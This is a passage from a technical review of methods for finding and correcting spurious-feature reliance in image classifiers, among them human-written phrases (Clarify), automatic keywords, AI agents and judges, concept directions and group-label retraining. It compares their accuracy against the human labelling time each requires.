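An invented example shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose the phrase perfectly separates the 56 waterbirds on land from the 1,057 on water, and the average loss is 2.0 on land and 0.1 on water. Suppose also that a change to the model would lower the loss on land to 1.5 but raise the loss on water to 0.15. Ordinary training would not make the change, because the average loss over all the pictures would rise from 0.196 to 0.218, but Clarify would, because the larger loss would fall from 2.0 to 1.5.

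Words can describe features that a mask can't isolate. In the paper's illustration, a model that should tell squares from ovals relies on their colour, and the user types "red". Gender was too spread out to mask in the CelebA faces, but one participant in the user study reported that "men" was among their best-scoring phrases.

### What 26 people achieved in a few minutes

Lee, Lam and colleagues recruited 26 native English speakers online who had some programming experience but did not necessarily know any machine learning. After a short tutorial, each participant described the failures of one bird classifier and one hair-colour classifier. The software had already picked the class with the highest error rate. Participants took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset (standard deviation 2.5 minutes) to look for the fault, describe it and revise the description.

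The table shows accuracy in percent for a frozen CLIP network with a retrained last layer. The methods in the last two rows use group labels. DFR retrains the last layer on balanced data, and Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group.

| | Birds, worst group | Birds, average | Blond hair, worst group | Blond hair, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
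| Ordinary training, classes weighted equally | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Phrases, average participant | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Phrases, best participant | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| Phrases, researchers' own | 75.7 | 83.8 | 89.1 | 92.1 |
| Group labels, DFR | 78.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| Group labels, Group DRO | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

On blond hair, the average participant's phrases raised worst-group accuracy by more than 50 points, to 18 points above the version with equal class weights, and lowered average accuracy only slightly. On birds, they raised worst-group accuracy by only 6.4 points and lowered average accuracy by 12. Both methods with group labels did better than the average participant on both measures.

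The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 17.1 points across the two datasets, but the gain depends on the baseline. It is about 30 points over the plain version of ordinary training and about 12 points over the version that did best on each dataset.

#### How the researchers chose each person's phrase

These averages use only each participant's best phrase. The researchers retrained a model with each phrase and kept the one that gave the highest worst-group accuracy for each person. That choice requires group labels, which Clarify is meant to make unnecessary. The paper doesn't say whether the choice was based on validation or test pictures. If the researchers used test pictures, the results are more optimistic still.

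A developer without group labels would have to choose a phrase by its score $E$, which needs only class labels. Clarify's instructions for retraining say to keep the phrase with the highest score for each class. Participants' phrases scored as high as the researchers' own or higher, so choosing by score might work well, but the averages in the table don't show whether it does.

Results also varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 9 points on birds. If their results followed a bell curve, about a quarter of participants would have left the model worse than ordinary training did, even with their best phrase. Some people wrote phrases that were too general, such as "the model is wrong", or just named the class. Others found only obvious faults, such as a large object. Developers could ask five people, which would take less than 15 minutes in total, and use the highest-scoring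 phrase.

The gain also depends on the network. With a larger version of CLIP, ordinary training already reached 79.5% accuracy in the worst group on birds, and the researchers' own phrase raised this by only 2.3 points.

### Thirty-one failures in ImageNet

Lee, Lam and colleagues then used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, without being told what to look for. Software first removed classes that the model nearly always got right or wrong, because these had too few incorrect or correct predictions to compare. It then captioned the images in the remaining classes, extracted up to 50 keywords per class and scored them. The researchers reviewed the 100 classes with the highest-scoring keywords, starting from the top ten keywords for each class.

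They found 31 failures. For example, the model recognised sliding doors inside buildings but misclassified every sliding door on a car. At the participants' average of 2.7 minutes per class, reviewing 100 classes would take four and a half hours. Neuhaus and colleagues' reviewer took about three times as long but found ten times as many features.

Retraining the last layer with the 31 phrases and no new pictures raised average accuracy on the hard subsets from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. However, the retrained model was still wrong on more than 70% of the hard pictures.

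Part of the original model's lower accuracy on the hard subsets may also be due to chance. Each class has only 50 validation pictures, and the researchers picked phrases that separated the errors among those same pictures, so the hard subsets probably include some pictures that the model got wrong by bad luck. But on a second test set, the original model again did worse on the hard subset in 25 of the 31 classes, so most of the failures seem to be real.

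People can also name failures that don't come from a spurious feature. A model may fail on a car with a sliding door because few such cars were in its training data. In the face pictures, participants described groups such as "dirty blonde", where the model and the labels may separate hair colours differently. A person still has to decide whether a description refers to an irrelevant cue, a rare type of example or an unclear label.

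### Letting software write the description

Clarify's keywords for ImageNet follow an earlier method that leaves the person out of the search. In Bias-to-Text, which Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, a captioning model describes each picture that the classifier got wrong. Software extracts common keywords from the captions and uses CLIP to score each keyword $a$:

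$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the average similarity between the keyword and a set of pictures. A word such as "bird" fits both sets, so it scores about zero, while "bamboo", which appears behind many misclassified waterbirds, scores high. For the waterbirds, higher keyword scores were associated with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.95.

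The software then uses the high-scoring keywords to guess each training picture's group, and the developers retrain with those guesses in place of group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% to 90.7% on the bird task and from 47.7% to 90.4% on the blond-hair task. With true group labels, the same training method reached 89.9% and 90.0%, so the guesses worked just as well.

These scores are higher than Clarify's, but the two papers trained different networks, so it is fairer to compare each method with Group DRO, which both papers tested. Bias-to-Text matched Group DRO on both datasets, while Clarify's average participant was 11.5 points below it on birds and 5.5 points below on blond hair. Human phrases therefore seem to add little for spurious features that a captioning model readily describes, such as a forest or a man.

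#### What the automatic keywords missed

Lee, Lam and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text on the 31 ImageNet classes where they had found failures. Their own phrase for the failure was never the top keyword, and it was in the top ten for only 5 classes. The model's accuracy was 45.2% on pictures described by the top keywords and 21.1% on pictures described by the researchers' phrases, so the keywords described easier pictures. Retraining with the keywords slightly lowered accuracy on the pictures they described, to 44.3%.

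The table gives examples. Its last column shows another keyword from the same list and how many of the pictures with that keyword the model got right.

| Class | Researchers' phrase | Top keyword | Another keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bighorn | rocky hillside | goat | sheep (0 of 9) |
| Rifle | wooden barrel | person | soldier (0 of 8) |
| Academic gown | many people in robes | person | students (0 of 7) |
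| Spotlight | shining | street lamp | city (0 of 3) |

"Goat" and "sheep" describe the animal itself, so there is no reason to avoid relying on them. "Street lamp" applied to only one picture. A person reading the list could discard all three immediately, but the score doesn't distinguish legitimate features from irrelevant ones.

The comparison disadvantages Bias-to-Text in two ways. The researchers tested it only on classes where Clarify had already succeeded, and they used the top keyword without letting a person choose. Kim and colleagues state that Bias-to-Text is meant to assist users, who make the final judgement. The keywords "soldier" and "students" look like useful leads, and a person could review all 310 keywords for these classes in about 26 minutes at five seconds each. Clarify's users also started from automatic keywords on ImageNet, so the experiment mostly measures what people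 add by choosing and rewording.

A person reading the list also can't choose a word that no caption contains. Kim and colleagues tested five captioning models on the benchmark datasets. The words "man", "forest" and "beach" appeared in captions from all five, but "lake" appeared in captions from only one. They warn that such models may write uninformative captions for medical and satellite images. Clarify's users can look at the images themselves, but CLIP also has limited coverage of medical images, so it may fail to find the ones that a doctor's phrase describes.

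### AI models that propose and test features

Later methods use more capable models and rely less on captions. *LADDER* (2024) has the language model GPT-4o hypothesize why a classifier fails. It then estimates which pictures have each suspected attribute and trains a separate last layer for each hypothesis, without human annotation. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) compares its automatic list of spurious attributes with lists from human reviewers by removing the attributes on each list and measuring accuracy on unfamiliar data. The automatic list did as well or better, which shows that it was useful for the repair, but the test did not measure whether people would agree with each item on it.

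*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) studied multimodal models, which take pictures and text as input. GPT-4 suggests 32 objects or backgrounds that often accompany a given object, such as a street for a fire hydrant, and then answers questions that filter out unsuitable ones. A detector finds pictures with and without each suggested feature, and the software measures how much the tested model's accuracy differs between the two groups. The paper checked one step, the detection, against people, who agreed with the detector about whether a feature was present 93% of the time on one dataset and 90% on another.

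That figure covers only whether the feature is in the picture. GPT-4 decides whether the feature is irrelevant to the task, a judgement Singla and Feizi paid five workers to make. The suggestions also come from general knowledge, so GPT-4 would probably suggest a street as a cue for a hydrant, but not a particular hospital's tag. The filter removes cues the detector can't find, such as sunlight. Hosseini and colleagues say they aim for reliable findings rather than a complete list.

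#### An agent that runs experiments

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automated the search further in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent, SAIA, runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It looks at the pictures that a classifier scores highest, forms a hypothesis, and generates or edits pictures to test it. It then checks its conclusion by generating new pictures with and without the suspected attribute. If the classifier's scores don't differ as expected, the agent starts again. It can run for up to ten rounds, but it usually stopped after two to four.

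The researchers tested it on 130 models with a known, artificial reliance, such as a bird detector whose score drops when there is no beach. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than descriptions from agents that didn't check their conclusions. GPT-4 judged how close the descriptions were to the true answer, so this part of the test doesn't measure agreement with people.

SAIA did much worse when a model relied on more than one attribute. When the model needed both attributes, as with a wooden bench on a beach, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. The second case resembles the skin classifier, where Friedrich and colleagues noticed dark corners after they had penalised the model's use of the plasters. A developer who repairs the first feature would need to run the agent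 again on the repaired model.

The agent also did worse when the model being tested relied on something unusual, such as an apron detector that works only when a man wears the apron. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors limit the hypotheses it generates and may lead to confirmation bias. This is a weakness when searching for unknown artefacts, because they are often surprising.

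The researchers leave people to decide only whether a reliance is harmful. SAIA found that YOLOv8, a model that detects objects on roads, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Crosswalks are evidence that pedestrians may be near, but a car also has to detect people who cross elsewhere. A person can make that judgement from one sentence and a few pictures, without reviewing attribution maps.

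### AI models as judges of attribution maps

AI models could also replace the workers who give yes-or-no answers. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, blacked out every part of a picture that the attribution map did not highlight. They then asked a vision-language model whether the visible part supported the classifier's prediction, to be answered with a score from 0 to 5 and a written reason. On 200 pictures, they compared these scores with the average of their own scores.

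| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people, blacked-out pictures | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with people, coloured heatmaps | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Written output acceptable, blacked-out pictures | 86% | 79% |
| Written output acceptable, coloured heatmaps | 76% | 54% |

The average correlation between two of the human scorers was 0.71. The real gap between the models and people is probably wider than the difference between these correlations, because the models' scores were compared with an average over people, which is less noisy than one person's scores. Gemini's correlation rose to 0.64 when the researchers blacked out more of each picture. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may agree with people more closely.

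The researchers also trained 31 classifiers on pictures of cats and dogs. For some classifiers, every cat in the training pictures had a red dot. The researchers counted how often each classifier made a wrong prediction or got a low score for its map. This rate correlated at 0.70 with whether the training pictures had dots. A developer could use it to decide which models to inspect first, but would misjudge some of them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend their method only as support for a researcher who makes the main decisions.

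The models used as judges may also rely on the spurious features they are supposed to detect. Hosseini and colleagues found that all five multimodal models they tested, including one from 2026, relied significantly on spurious features. Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as warehouses. It also reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes without one as in random pictures without one. If an attribution map highlights only the street, such a judge might therefore answer that the hydrant is visible and approve the map. Mentioning the spurious features in the prompt did not help much.

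People then have to check the judge as well as the classifier. *ExCritique* (2026) is an interface for this work. It shows the explanations that vision-language models write for a whole dataset alongside automatic quality scores, so a person can filter the explanations and look for misleading scores.

Replacing people with an AI judge saves little time on yes-or-no questions about maps. SLIM's 120 judgements take about nine minutes, and checking 100 of the AI judge's answers at the same speed would take seven and a half. An AI model could save much more time in a search through a network's units. At the pace of Moayeri and colleagues' workers, having five people judge every pair for all of ImageNet takes more than 300 hours. If an AI model narrowed the list to the pairs that people marked as spurious, checking them would take about 39 hours, though the workers wouldn't see any feature that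 the model had wrongly discarded.

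## Labelling artefact examples with the model's help

Once developers know that a skin classifier relies on rulers, they often have to find the pictures that contain one. Several repairs start from a concept direction, and fitting that direction requires examples with and without rulers. Anyone can recognise a ruler, but telling a reflection on the skin from a pale patch may require a doctor. Checking all 25,331 pictures in the ISIC dataset that Pahde and colleagues used would take about 35 hours at five seconds a picture.

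They reduce this work by having the model sort the pictures first. Their procedure extends Reveal2Revise, a debugging loop that Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reveal to Revise*.

### Ranking pictures along a concept direction

The extended procedure works as follows:

1. A person starts with a few pictures that contain the artefact, for example from a cluster of similar attribution maps.
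2. Software records each picture's activations $a(x)$ in one layer of the network, keeping only each channel's highest value across all positions. It then fits a concept direction $h$ that separates the known examples from the other pictures.
3. It gives every picture that doesn't yet have an artefact label the score $s(x) = h^\top a(x)$.
4. The person inspects the pictures with the highest scores and labels those that contain the artefact.
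5. The software fits the direction again with the corrected labels, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the labels stop changing.

The person never rechecks pictures that already have an artefact label, so a mistake among the first examples stays in the set. With ten examples, one mistake is a tenth of the set, and rechecking all ten would take less than a minute.

This can reduce the number of pictures a person has to inspect. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pictures (2%) contain a ruler, and a doctor already knows of ten. The doctor inspects 100 pictures per round.

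| Round | Pictures inspected | Share with a ruler | Rulers known afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60% | 70 |
| 2 | 100 | 70% | 140 |
| 3 | 100 | 40% | 180 |
| 4 | 100 | 5% | 185 |

After three rounds, the doctor has found 90% of the rulers by looking at 300 images, which takes 25 minutes at five seconds each. Finding the same 170 additional rulers in random order would take about 8,900 images and more than 12 hours. The doctor finds so few in the fourth round that they would probably stop there. Finding the first ten rulers at random would take about 500 images, more than the three rounds combined, so it is worth getting those ten from a cluster or from the top images of a neural feature.

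### How good the rankings were

Pahde and colleagues tested the rankings on three sets of medical images: skin lesions, pictures of the gut and chest X-rays. Their main measure was average precision. To calculate it, they take each picture with the artefact, find the share of pictures ranked at or above it that contain the artefact, and average these shares. A score of 1 means every picture with the artefact ranks above every picture without it.

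The table shows the scores for three of ResNet50's four main blocks. In each cell, the first number is for a concept direction and the second is for the best single unit.

| | First block | Third block | Fourth block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster on skin | 1.00 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.86 |
| Ruler on skin | 0.87 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.65 |
| Black circle on skin (inserted) | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.86 / 0.26 | 0.91 / 0.54 |
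| Timestamp on gut picture (inserted) | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| Pacemaker in chest X-ray | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.83 / 0.20 | 0.77 / 0.95 |
| Brighter chest X-ray (inserted) | 1.00 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.90 |

Directions usually ranked the pictures better than single units did, and by a wide margin for rulers and black circles. The clearest exception was the pacemaker, for which one unit in the fourth block did better than any direction. Pahde and colleagues used labelled validation pictures to pick the best unit, so a developer without labels would have to recognise it from its top images.

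The choice of layer mattered little for plasters but a lot for pacemakers. A person following the pacemaker ranking from the first block would mostly look at X-rays without pacemakers. Developers could compare layers by inspecting the top 20 pictures from each, or 80 pictures for four layers.

Another common measure is the chance that a random picture with the artefact ranks above a random one without it, but this can hide such differences. For timestamps, the chance was 0.98 in two layers of VGG16, an older image network, while average precision was 0.74 in one layer and 0.43 in the other. When few pictures contain the artefact, even a small share of the clean pictures can fill the top of the list if they are ranked too high.

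Pahde and colleagues measured ranking quality but not human time. They don't report how many pictures anyone inspected or how many rounds it took. They also seem to have fitted the directions to all the available training labels, so the results in the table are closer to those expected at the end of the process than after a first round based on ten examples.

The rankings also revealed artefacts that the existing labels had missed. Among the high-scoring skin pictures without a ruler label, the researchers found one with a ruler, and they found an unlabelled pacemaker in the same way. Another skin picture had barely visible ink from a skin marker. The researchers give only examples, so the number of missing labels is unknown. Missing labels make the measured precision lower than the true precision, because each artefact that is correctly found but unlabelled counts as a mistake.

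### How few examples are enough

Developers can collect pictures without the artefact with almost no effort. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) suggests using a set of random pictures. If an artefact appears in 2% of pictures, about 98% of a random set will be free of it without any checking. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that random pictures are plentiful but examples of a concept are hard to collect, with about 50 per concept in one widely used dataset, so it studies how many random pictures are needed to get a stable direction.

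There is little evidence on how many artefact examples are needed. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) cites earlier recommendations of 10 to 20 images and of 50. In its test, directions fitted to 10, 20 and 50 examples gave average importance scores of 0.098, 0.084 and 0.115. The researchers saw no trend and set their minimum at 20. But they were measuring how important concepts were to a weather model, which is a different task from ranking images by whether they contain a ruler.

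Ten to 50 examples therefore seems a reasonable start, but which ones a person picks may matter as much as how many. If they all show black rulers, the ranking may miss transparent ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* also recommends taking the examples with and without the artefact from the same class. If all the plasters are on benign lesions and most of the pictures without plasters show malignant ones, the direction will partly separate benign from malignant.

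### Masks without drawing

The same direction can show where the artefact is in a picture. The score $s$ adds up the contributions of the layer's activations, so software can start from the separate contributions

$$R(x) = a(x) \circ h$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two entry by entry. It passes them back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that SpRAy also uses. This produces a heatmap of the ruler even if the classifier's own attribution map highlights mostly other things. A standard thresholding technique, Otsu's method, then divides the pixels into two groups by their values, and the higher group becomes the mask.

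Pahde and colleagues tested the masks against the true positions of the artefacts they had inserted. They measured overlap as the area covered by both the mask and the artefact, divided by the area covered by at least one of them. The best overlap for timestamps was 0.68. For black circles, it never exceeded 0.16, because the networks responded to the edge of the circle rather than the whole dark area.

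The best layer for ranking can be a poor choice for masks. Of the four VGG16 layers tested, the earliest ranked timestamps best, with an average precision of 0.85, but located them worst, with an overlap of 0.26.

Pahde and colleagues then applied Ross and colleagues' penalty on masked pixels, using the automatic masks. The table shows percentage accuracy on test pictures that all contain the artefact.

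| | VGG16, black circles | VGG16, timestamps | ResNet50, black circles | ResNet50, timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 25 | 67 | 28 | 62 |
| Automatic masks | 73 | 95 | 43 | 76 |
| True masks | 73 | 96 | 51 | 82 |

For VGG16, the automatic masks worked about as well as the true ones, although the overlap for black circles was at most 0.14 in every layer. A mask that covers only the edge may be enough if the model uses the edge. This fits Friedrich and colleagues' finding that masks covering half of an artefact hardly weakened the penalty. For ResNet50, the automatic masks produced a smaller gain than the true ones.

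A person still has to check the masks. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) made masks for plasters, skin markers and reflections in a similar way, and sorted the heatmaps by hand to remove those that highlighted something else. If sorting takes 4.5 seconds per picture, like the yes-or-no judgements in Xuan and colleagues' study, 200 heatmaps take 15 minutes, while drawing 200 masks at one minute each would take more than three hours. Developers can also reuse the finished masks to repair other networks.

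### Repairs along the direction

A mask can't isolate a change in brightness, but the rankings for brighter X-rays were almost perfect. A repair that uses the direction can therefore handle such a feature, and it needs only a yes-or-no label for each picture. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced a family of these repairs called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC.

The simplest one removes the direction from the activations. If $v$ is the concept direction scaled to length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of pictures without the artefact, the network replaces $a(x)$ with

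$$a'(x) = a(x) - v\,v^\top\big(a(x) - z\big)$$

Every picture then has the same value along $v$ as the average clean picture, so later layers can't use that direction to tell pictures apart. This projection needs no training. If the developers train the model further, *Reproducibility study* recommends changing only the layers after the projection, because the network may otherwise learn to represent the artefact in another direction.

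Another method in the family instead adds the artefact's direction to the activations of pictures from all classes during training, so that the artefact no longer helps predict the label.

The third repair, from *From Hope to Safety* (2023), adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{dir}} = \big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The penalty is large if moving slightly along $h$ would change the output. It works like Ross and colleagues' penalty but uses a direction instead of a mask. The model can learn to use other evidence while it trains.

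#### A different direction for repairs

The direction that ranks pictures best may not be the best one for a repair. In an invented example, a ruler raises the activation of one channel, while bright lighting raises that channel and a second one equally. A classifier that detects rulers would subtract the second channel from the first to cancel out the lighting, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. This direction ranks pictures well, but adding a ruler changes only the first channel, so a repair should remove $(1, 0)$.

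Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend a classifier's direction for finding pictures and a pattern direction for repairing the model:

$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\text{cov}(a, t)}{\text{var}(t)}$$

where $t$ is 1 for pictures with the artefact and 0 for the others. With such labels, the formula gives the difference between the average activations of the two sets. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that pattern directions were also better at reducing a model's sensitivity to artefacts. Both directions use the same labels, so the person has no extra work.

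#### Results on medical data

The table shows ResNet50's accuracy in percent. In each cell, the first number is for clean test pictures and the second is for test pictures that all contain the artefact.

| | Skin, black circles | Gut, timestamps | Chest, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 87 / 28 | 97 / 62 | 81 / 44 |
| Penalty on true masks | 84 / 51 | 97 / 82 | – |
| Penalty along the direction | 86 / 76 | 97 / 96 | 82 / 79 |
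| Projection for all pictures | 82 / 59 | 83 / 92 | 72 / 76 |
| Projection under set conditions | 87 / 60 | 97 / 92 | 81 / 76 |

The penalty along the direction nearly closed the gap between clean and altered pictures for timestamps and brightness, and it did better than a penalty with perfect masks. Yes-or-no labels were therefore more useful than outlines for this network. On VGG16, the penalty with perfect masks did better on black circles, 73% to 64%.

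In the training data, the static noise inserted into heart recordings was associated with one condition. When every test recording contained the noise, the unrepaired model reported that condition in 43% of the cases without it. The penalty along the direction reduced this to 9%, and projection reduced it to 2%.

The same repairs hardly worked on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. With the penalty along the direction, accuracy rose only from 27% to 31% on pictures with black circles and stayed at 42% on those with timestamps. The model's measured sensitivity along the direction fell to zero, the best possible result on that measure, but the model could presumably still detect the artefacts in other ways. A penalty with true masks reached 59% accuracy with black circles and 54% with timestamps. The direction still ranked most artefacts well, so the labelling could be worthwhile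 even where this repair fails.

*Reproducibility study* tested projection and the penalty independently and found that repairs based on explanations generally did better than other repairs. The most consistent method in that comparison was training the model on edited pictures.

### Damage to valid features

Projection is safe only if nothing useful lies along the artefact's direction. Suppose a network has one channel for reflections and another for pale skin, and the fitted direction is $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ because the two look alike. The average clean picture has activations of $(0, 1)$. A picture with very pale skin and no reflection has activations of $(0, 4)$, which projection changes to about $(-1.4, 2.9)$. The picture contained no artefact, but projection removed more than a quarter of its pale-skin signal.

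Bareeva and colleagues found this kind of overlap in a real skin classifier. Some pictures without reflections scored high on the reflection direction because they showed pale skin or white patches, which could be relevant to the diagnosis. Such pictures would also rank high, and the person labelling would have to separate them from pictures with real reflections.

To limit the damage, the researchers apply the projection only when the model predicts a class associated with the artefact, or when a simple detector finds the artefact in the picture. Developers can train the detector on the labels they already have. They can also require both conditions, or let an expert decide case by case.

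The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three networks after removing the directions for plasters, skin markers and reflections. The first number in each cell is for clean pictures, and the second is for pictures that all have a reflection pasted onto them.

| | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| All pictures | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
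| Only for affected classes | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Only if detected | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Both conditions | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Applying the projection to all pictures lowered clean accuracy by 16 to 34 points. For EfficientNet-B0, F1 fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. If F1 is averaged over the eight classes, a model that put every picture in one class and was right half the time would have about the same F1.

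Requiring both conditions restored almost all of the clean accuracy, but it also removed much of the benefit for VGG16 on pictures with reflections. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger the correction when it is needed. The class condition alone was the best compromise for ResNet18, and it improved accuracy on pictures with reflections for all three networks. The class condition takes little human effort, because a developer only has to state which classes go with each artefact.

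The class condition also protects the other classes. Removing the direction for hurdles from a horse classifier may weaken its response to stripes, which it needs to recognise zebras. But if a picture contains the artefact, the projection can still remove valid evidence.

#### Several artefacts at once

The damage can grow with the number of artefacts. Bareeva and colleagues removed the directions for ten background objects in a ten-class dataset of computer-generated birds, and ResNet18's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 93.3% to 3.6%, worse than guessing. With the class condition, accuracy stayed at 93.3%.

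Penalties with automatic masks seem safer for repeated repairs. In the 2023 study, Pahde and colleagues reduced a VGG16 skin classifier's reliance on skin markers, then plasters, then rulers, keeping the earlier penalties in place. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed, from 80.1% to 79.9%. The share of attribution on the artefacts fell from 18% to 15% for markers, from 46% to 16% for plasters and from 24% to 9% for rulers. Accuracy on pictures with the artefacts rose by only 0.6 to 3.1 points.

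A developer who follows this sequence needs a set of examples for each artefact, though repairing one artefact may also reduce the model's reliance on another. The first repair, for skin markers, also reduced the attribution on plasters from 46% to 35%. The researchers saw no new spurious features between rounds, but they retrained only the last layer and warn that new ones might appear if developers retrain more of the network.

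## Group labels as the alternative, and the labels hidden in tuning and checking

Developers who already know the spurious feature can repair a model without explanations, by asking people to label which pictures contain the feature and training on these group labels. When the feature is known, an explanation-driven repair is therefore worthwhile only if it achieves more than group labels would for the same human time.

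### Minimising the loss on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues used Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Every training picture needs a group label, which means 4,795 labels for Waterbirds.

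With standard settings, Group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training, but on CelebA both reached 41.1%. A large network can fit every training picture, including the rare ones, so even the worst group's training loss falls to almost zero and Group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. The method worked much better when the researchers prevented this, reaching 84.6% on Waterbirds with a strong penalty on large weights and 86.0% when they stopped training early. Developers who use it therefore have to choose a penalty or a stopping point, and they need a way to tell which choice is best for the worst group.

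### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs far fewer labels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, base the method on the observation that a network can learn the right evidence and still give it too little weight. They trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and it got 73.8% in the worst group but 93.7% when the test birds were shown on a plain grey background. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too much on the background.

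DFR corrects only that layer:

1. The developers train a network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. People label the spurious feature in each picture of the validation set.
3. The software keeps every picture from the smallest group and draws the same number from each of the others. On Waterbirds this gives 133 pictures per group, or 532 in total.
4. The developers freeze the rest of the network, discard its last layer and fit a new one to the balanced pictures. A penalty pushes the new layer to ignore features it doesn't need.
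5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random draws and average the weights.

Kirichenko and colleagues held out half of the validation set to choose the strength of the penalty, then refitted the layer on the whole set. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. In the same comparison, Group DRO, which used group labels for the training set as well, reached 91.4% and 88.9%.

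The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 pictures. Xuan and colleagues' workers took 4.9 seconds per picture to label bird backgrounds. At that speed, labelling the validation set would take 98 minutes, compared with 6.5 hours for the training set.

However, most developers would need longer than 98 minutes to get a set this useful. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) point out in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that the makers of Waterbirds balanced the backgrounds within each class of the validation set. A set of the same size drawn like the training data would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133. To collect 133 pictures of each rare group from such data, people would have to label about 5,300 backgrounds, which would take more than seven hours.

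CelebA's validation set is not balanced in this way. Only 182 of its 19,867 pictures show blond men, and labelling the whole set at the same speed would take 27 hours. But the developers already know who is blond, so they could ask for labels on just the 3,056 pictures of blond people and a few hundred of the others, where men and women are about equally common. That would take less than five hours.

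### How far the budget can shrink

LaBonte and colleagues tested how much data from the worst group is needed to retrain the last layer. They started with balanced sets, then replaced some of the rare pictures with common ones from the same class. On average over four datasets, the first quarter of the rare pictures produced 67% of the improvement over ordinary training. A developer who finds 30 waterbirds on land may therefore not need to keep looking until there are 133.

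They also retrained the last layer on held-out data with equal class weights and no group labels. This gave 92.6% on Waterbirds, which matches the 92.4% from their own version of DFR within the variation between runs. On CelebA it gave 73.7%, compared with 87.0% for DFR. The Waterbirds result still depends on group information, because the makers of the validation set had used the backgrounds to balance it.

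In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) reduce the number of labels needed by using some to predict others. They train a second network on part of the labelled set to recognise the spurious feature. This network also trains on its own confident predictions for unlabelled pictures, with a separate confidence threshold for each group so that common groups don't dominate. It then predicts the feature for every training picture, and the researchers use Group DRO to train the final model on those predictions. They choose the settings using the same labelled pictures, so the table covers everything except finding the feature and a final check.

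| Share of validation set labelled | Waterbirds: labels and time | Worst group | CelebA: labels and time | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,199 (98 min) | 89.0% | 19,867 (27 h) | 89.8% |
| 20% | 240 (20 min) | 88.9% | 3,973 (5.4 h) | 88.9% |
| 10% | 120 (10 min) | 88.9% | 1,987 (2.7 h) | 90.0% |
| 5% | 60 (5 min) | 87.1% | 993 (81 min) | 86.7% |

With 10% of the Waterbirds labels, only 58 pictures trained the second network, and six of them were from the worst group.

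These figures are hard for explanation-driven methods to beat. SLIM needed 120 yes-or-no judgements, or nine minutes, to reach 89.1% on Waterbirds, while 120 group labels take ten minutes and give 88.9%. On CelebA, judging explanations seems to save much more time. SLIM reached 86.4% with 100 judgements, whereas Nam and colleagues' method needed 993 labels for about the same result. Blond men make up only 1% of the pictures, so most random group labels go to common groups. Labelling only blond pictures would narrow this gap, but Nam and colleagues did not test that.

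### Methods that train without group labels

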